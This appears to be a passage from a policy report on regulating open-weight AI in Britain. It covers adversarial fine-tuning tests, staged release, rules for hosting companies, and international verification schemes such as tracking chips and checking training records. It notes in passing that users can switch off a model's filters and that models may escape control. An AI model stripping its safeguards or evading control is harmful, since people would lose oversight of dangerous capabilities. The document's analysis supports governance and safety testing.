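Anyone testing an open-weight model has to assume that attackers will modify it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The modified model was still weaker than o3, a closed model OpenAI already sold, and the company went ahead with publication. A law could require this kind of test and bar publication if the modified model crossed a set threshold. The company with the virology model would fail such a test, since its users could switch off the filters at once.

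Staged access would give testers more time. A developer might first offer the model through its own website, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them months later if testers had found nothing alarming. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it released four sizes of its GPT-2 model over nine months, beginning with the smallest. But as the LLaMA leak shows, one careless or dishonest researcher can end the second stage early.

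These measures do little about weights that a foreign developer has already published. Rules for hosting companies could help, because most people can't run the largest models themselves and many rent access from a host. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, many times what an ordinary laptop has. Britain could require hosts that serve British customers to filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and check the identity of people who want sensitive functions. OpenAI's October proposals would require such hosts to secure the systems they control, and Microsoft wants more of these identity checks. A rich criminal group could still buy its own machines, and smaller distilled models will gradually make hosts less necessary.

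Stronger defences would help regardless of where a model came from. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, hospitals and power companies can repair their software sooner, and governments can prepare vaccines and protective equipment. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, has asked AI developers to give more support to the people who defend critical infrastructure. She compared more than £2 trillion of yearly spending on AI worldwide with £80 million for AISI, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

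### The case for open weights

Defenders of open weights say the models are cheaper, spread power beyond a few companies, and let a hospital analyse records without sending them to anyone else. Independent researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, which a closed service usually prevents. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, would have been difficult to produce with a closed model. No foreign government can switch off a model that a business runs on its own computers. The June export controls made this advantage much clearer.

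They also argue that regulators should count only marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines and other models. This is a sensible test for most releases, as long as the regulator also limits the total risk.

Most of these benefits come from models that are far below a dangerous threshold in biology. A rule that restricted only models that fail a modification test would leave nearly all of them unrestricted. But a model barred for its virology abilities might also be the best one a small country could run independently. That loss seems justified to restrict an ability that could be used to start an epidemic, but it is harder to justify for ordinary hacking skills, which defenders also need.

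Metreweli wants independent pre-release testing to include open-weight models. Burnham's wish to keep powerful models away from bad actors also supports this, since a developer that publishes weights cannot choose who receives them.

### Forms of international agreement

Britain cannot make a developer in Beijing take a test, but China can. Governments could cooperate in several ways, each with different requirements.

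| Form | Verification | Enforcement | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | Members compare methods and results | None; members can leave | A few capable institutes are enough |
| Shared testing | Members repeat some of each other's tests | Each country refuses to admit untested models | The United States, where most frontier models originate |
| Agreed limits on development | Inspectors check chips and training records | Loss of access to chips or markets | The United States and China at least |
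| Convention | Governments report, and independent inspectors check | National laws, and trade measures against countries that stay out | As many countries as possible, including those that host data centres |

Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Singapore, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, without China. They have run joint tests, which help to show whether two institutes get the same result from the same model. But the network cannot require developers to provide a model for testing, and it cannot stop a release.

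Shared testing would address part of Reynolds's concern, since a company would face one test instead of several, but governments would have to trust each other with secrets. The October amendment would limit information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If Britain applied the same restriction to test results, it could not share them with Japan, Singapore and South Korea, which all belong to the network.

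Limits on development would be much harder to verify. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a three-part method:

1. AI chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on, in a form that inspectors can check later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
3. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

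The inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a company used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 (1 − 0.99^300). But the method assumes that the chips' records are accurate and that inspectors know where the chips are. It also works best for large training runs. A limit on developing better training methods would be far harder to check, because a few researchers could do that work on a small cluster.

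Promises between governments fail for the same reasons as promises from companies. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, did better. It made joining more attractive by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. An AI convention could restrict the sale of advanced chips to countries that refused inspection, although China would be unlikely to accept this unless joining gave it access to chips.

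The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discusses an existing AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which Britain signed in 2024. The convention is a poor model for frontier safety because it exempts national security and leaves each country considerable choice about how to deal with private companies.

Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek what the government calls a Manchester Compact, covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. The Commons committee is collecting evidence on a global convention for the same year. The G20's main attraction is that it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot bind its members. Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which China signed.

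An agreement could begin with measures the two powers might accept with little trust in each other, such as rapid warnings about escaped models and a shared test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Neither government gains from an epidemic or from a model that nobody controls. Limits on the pace of development would have to wait until inspections work.

Business Quarter reports that Burnham's plans leave Britain free to introduce protections before the talks finish. Britain could start with mandatory incident reports and a legal right to test models sold there, and promise to accept equivalent tests from other countries. A developer whose model had already passed an American or European test would then have little reason to keep it out of Britain.
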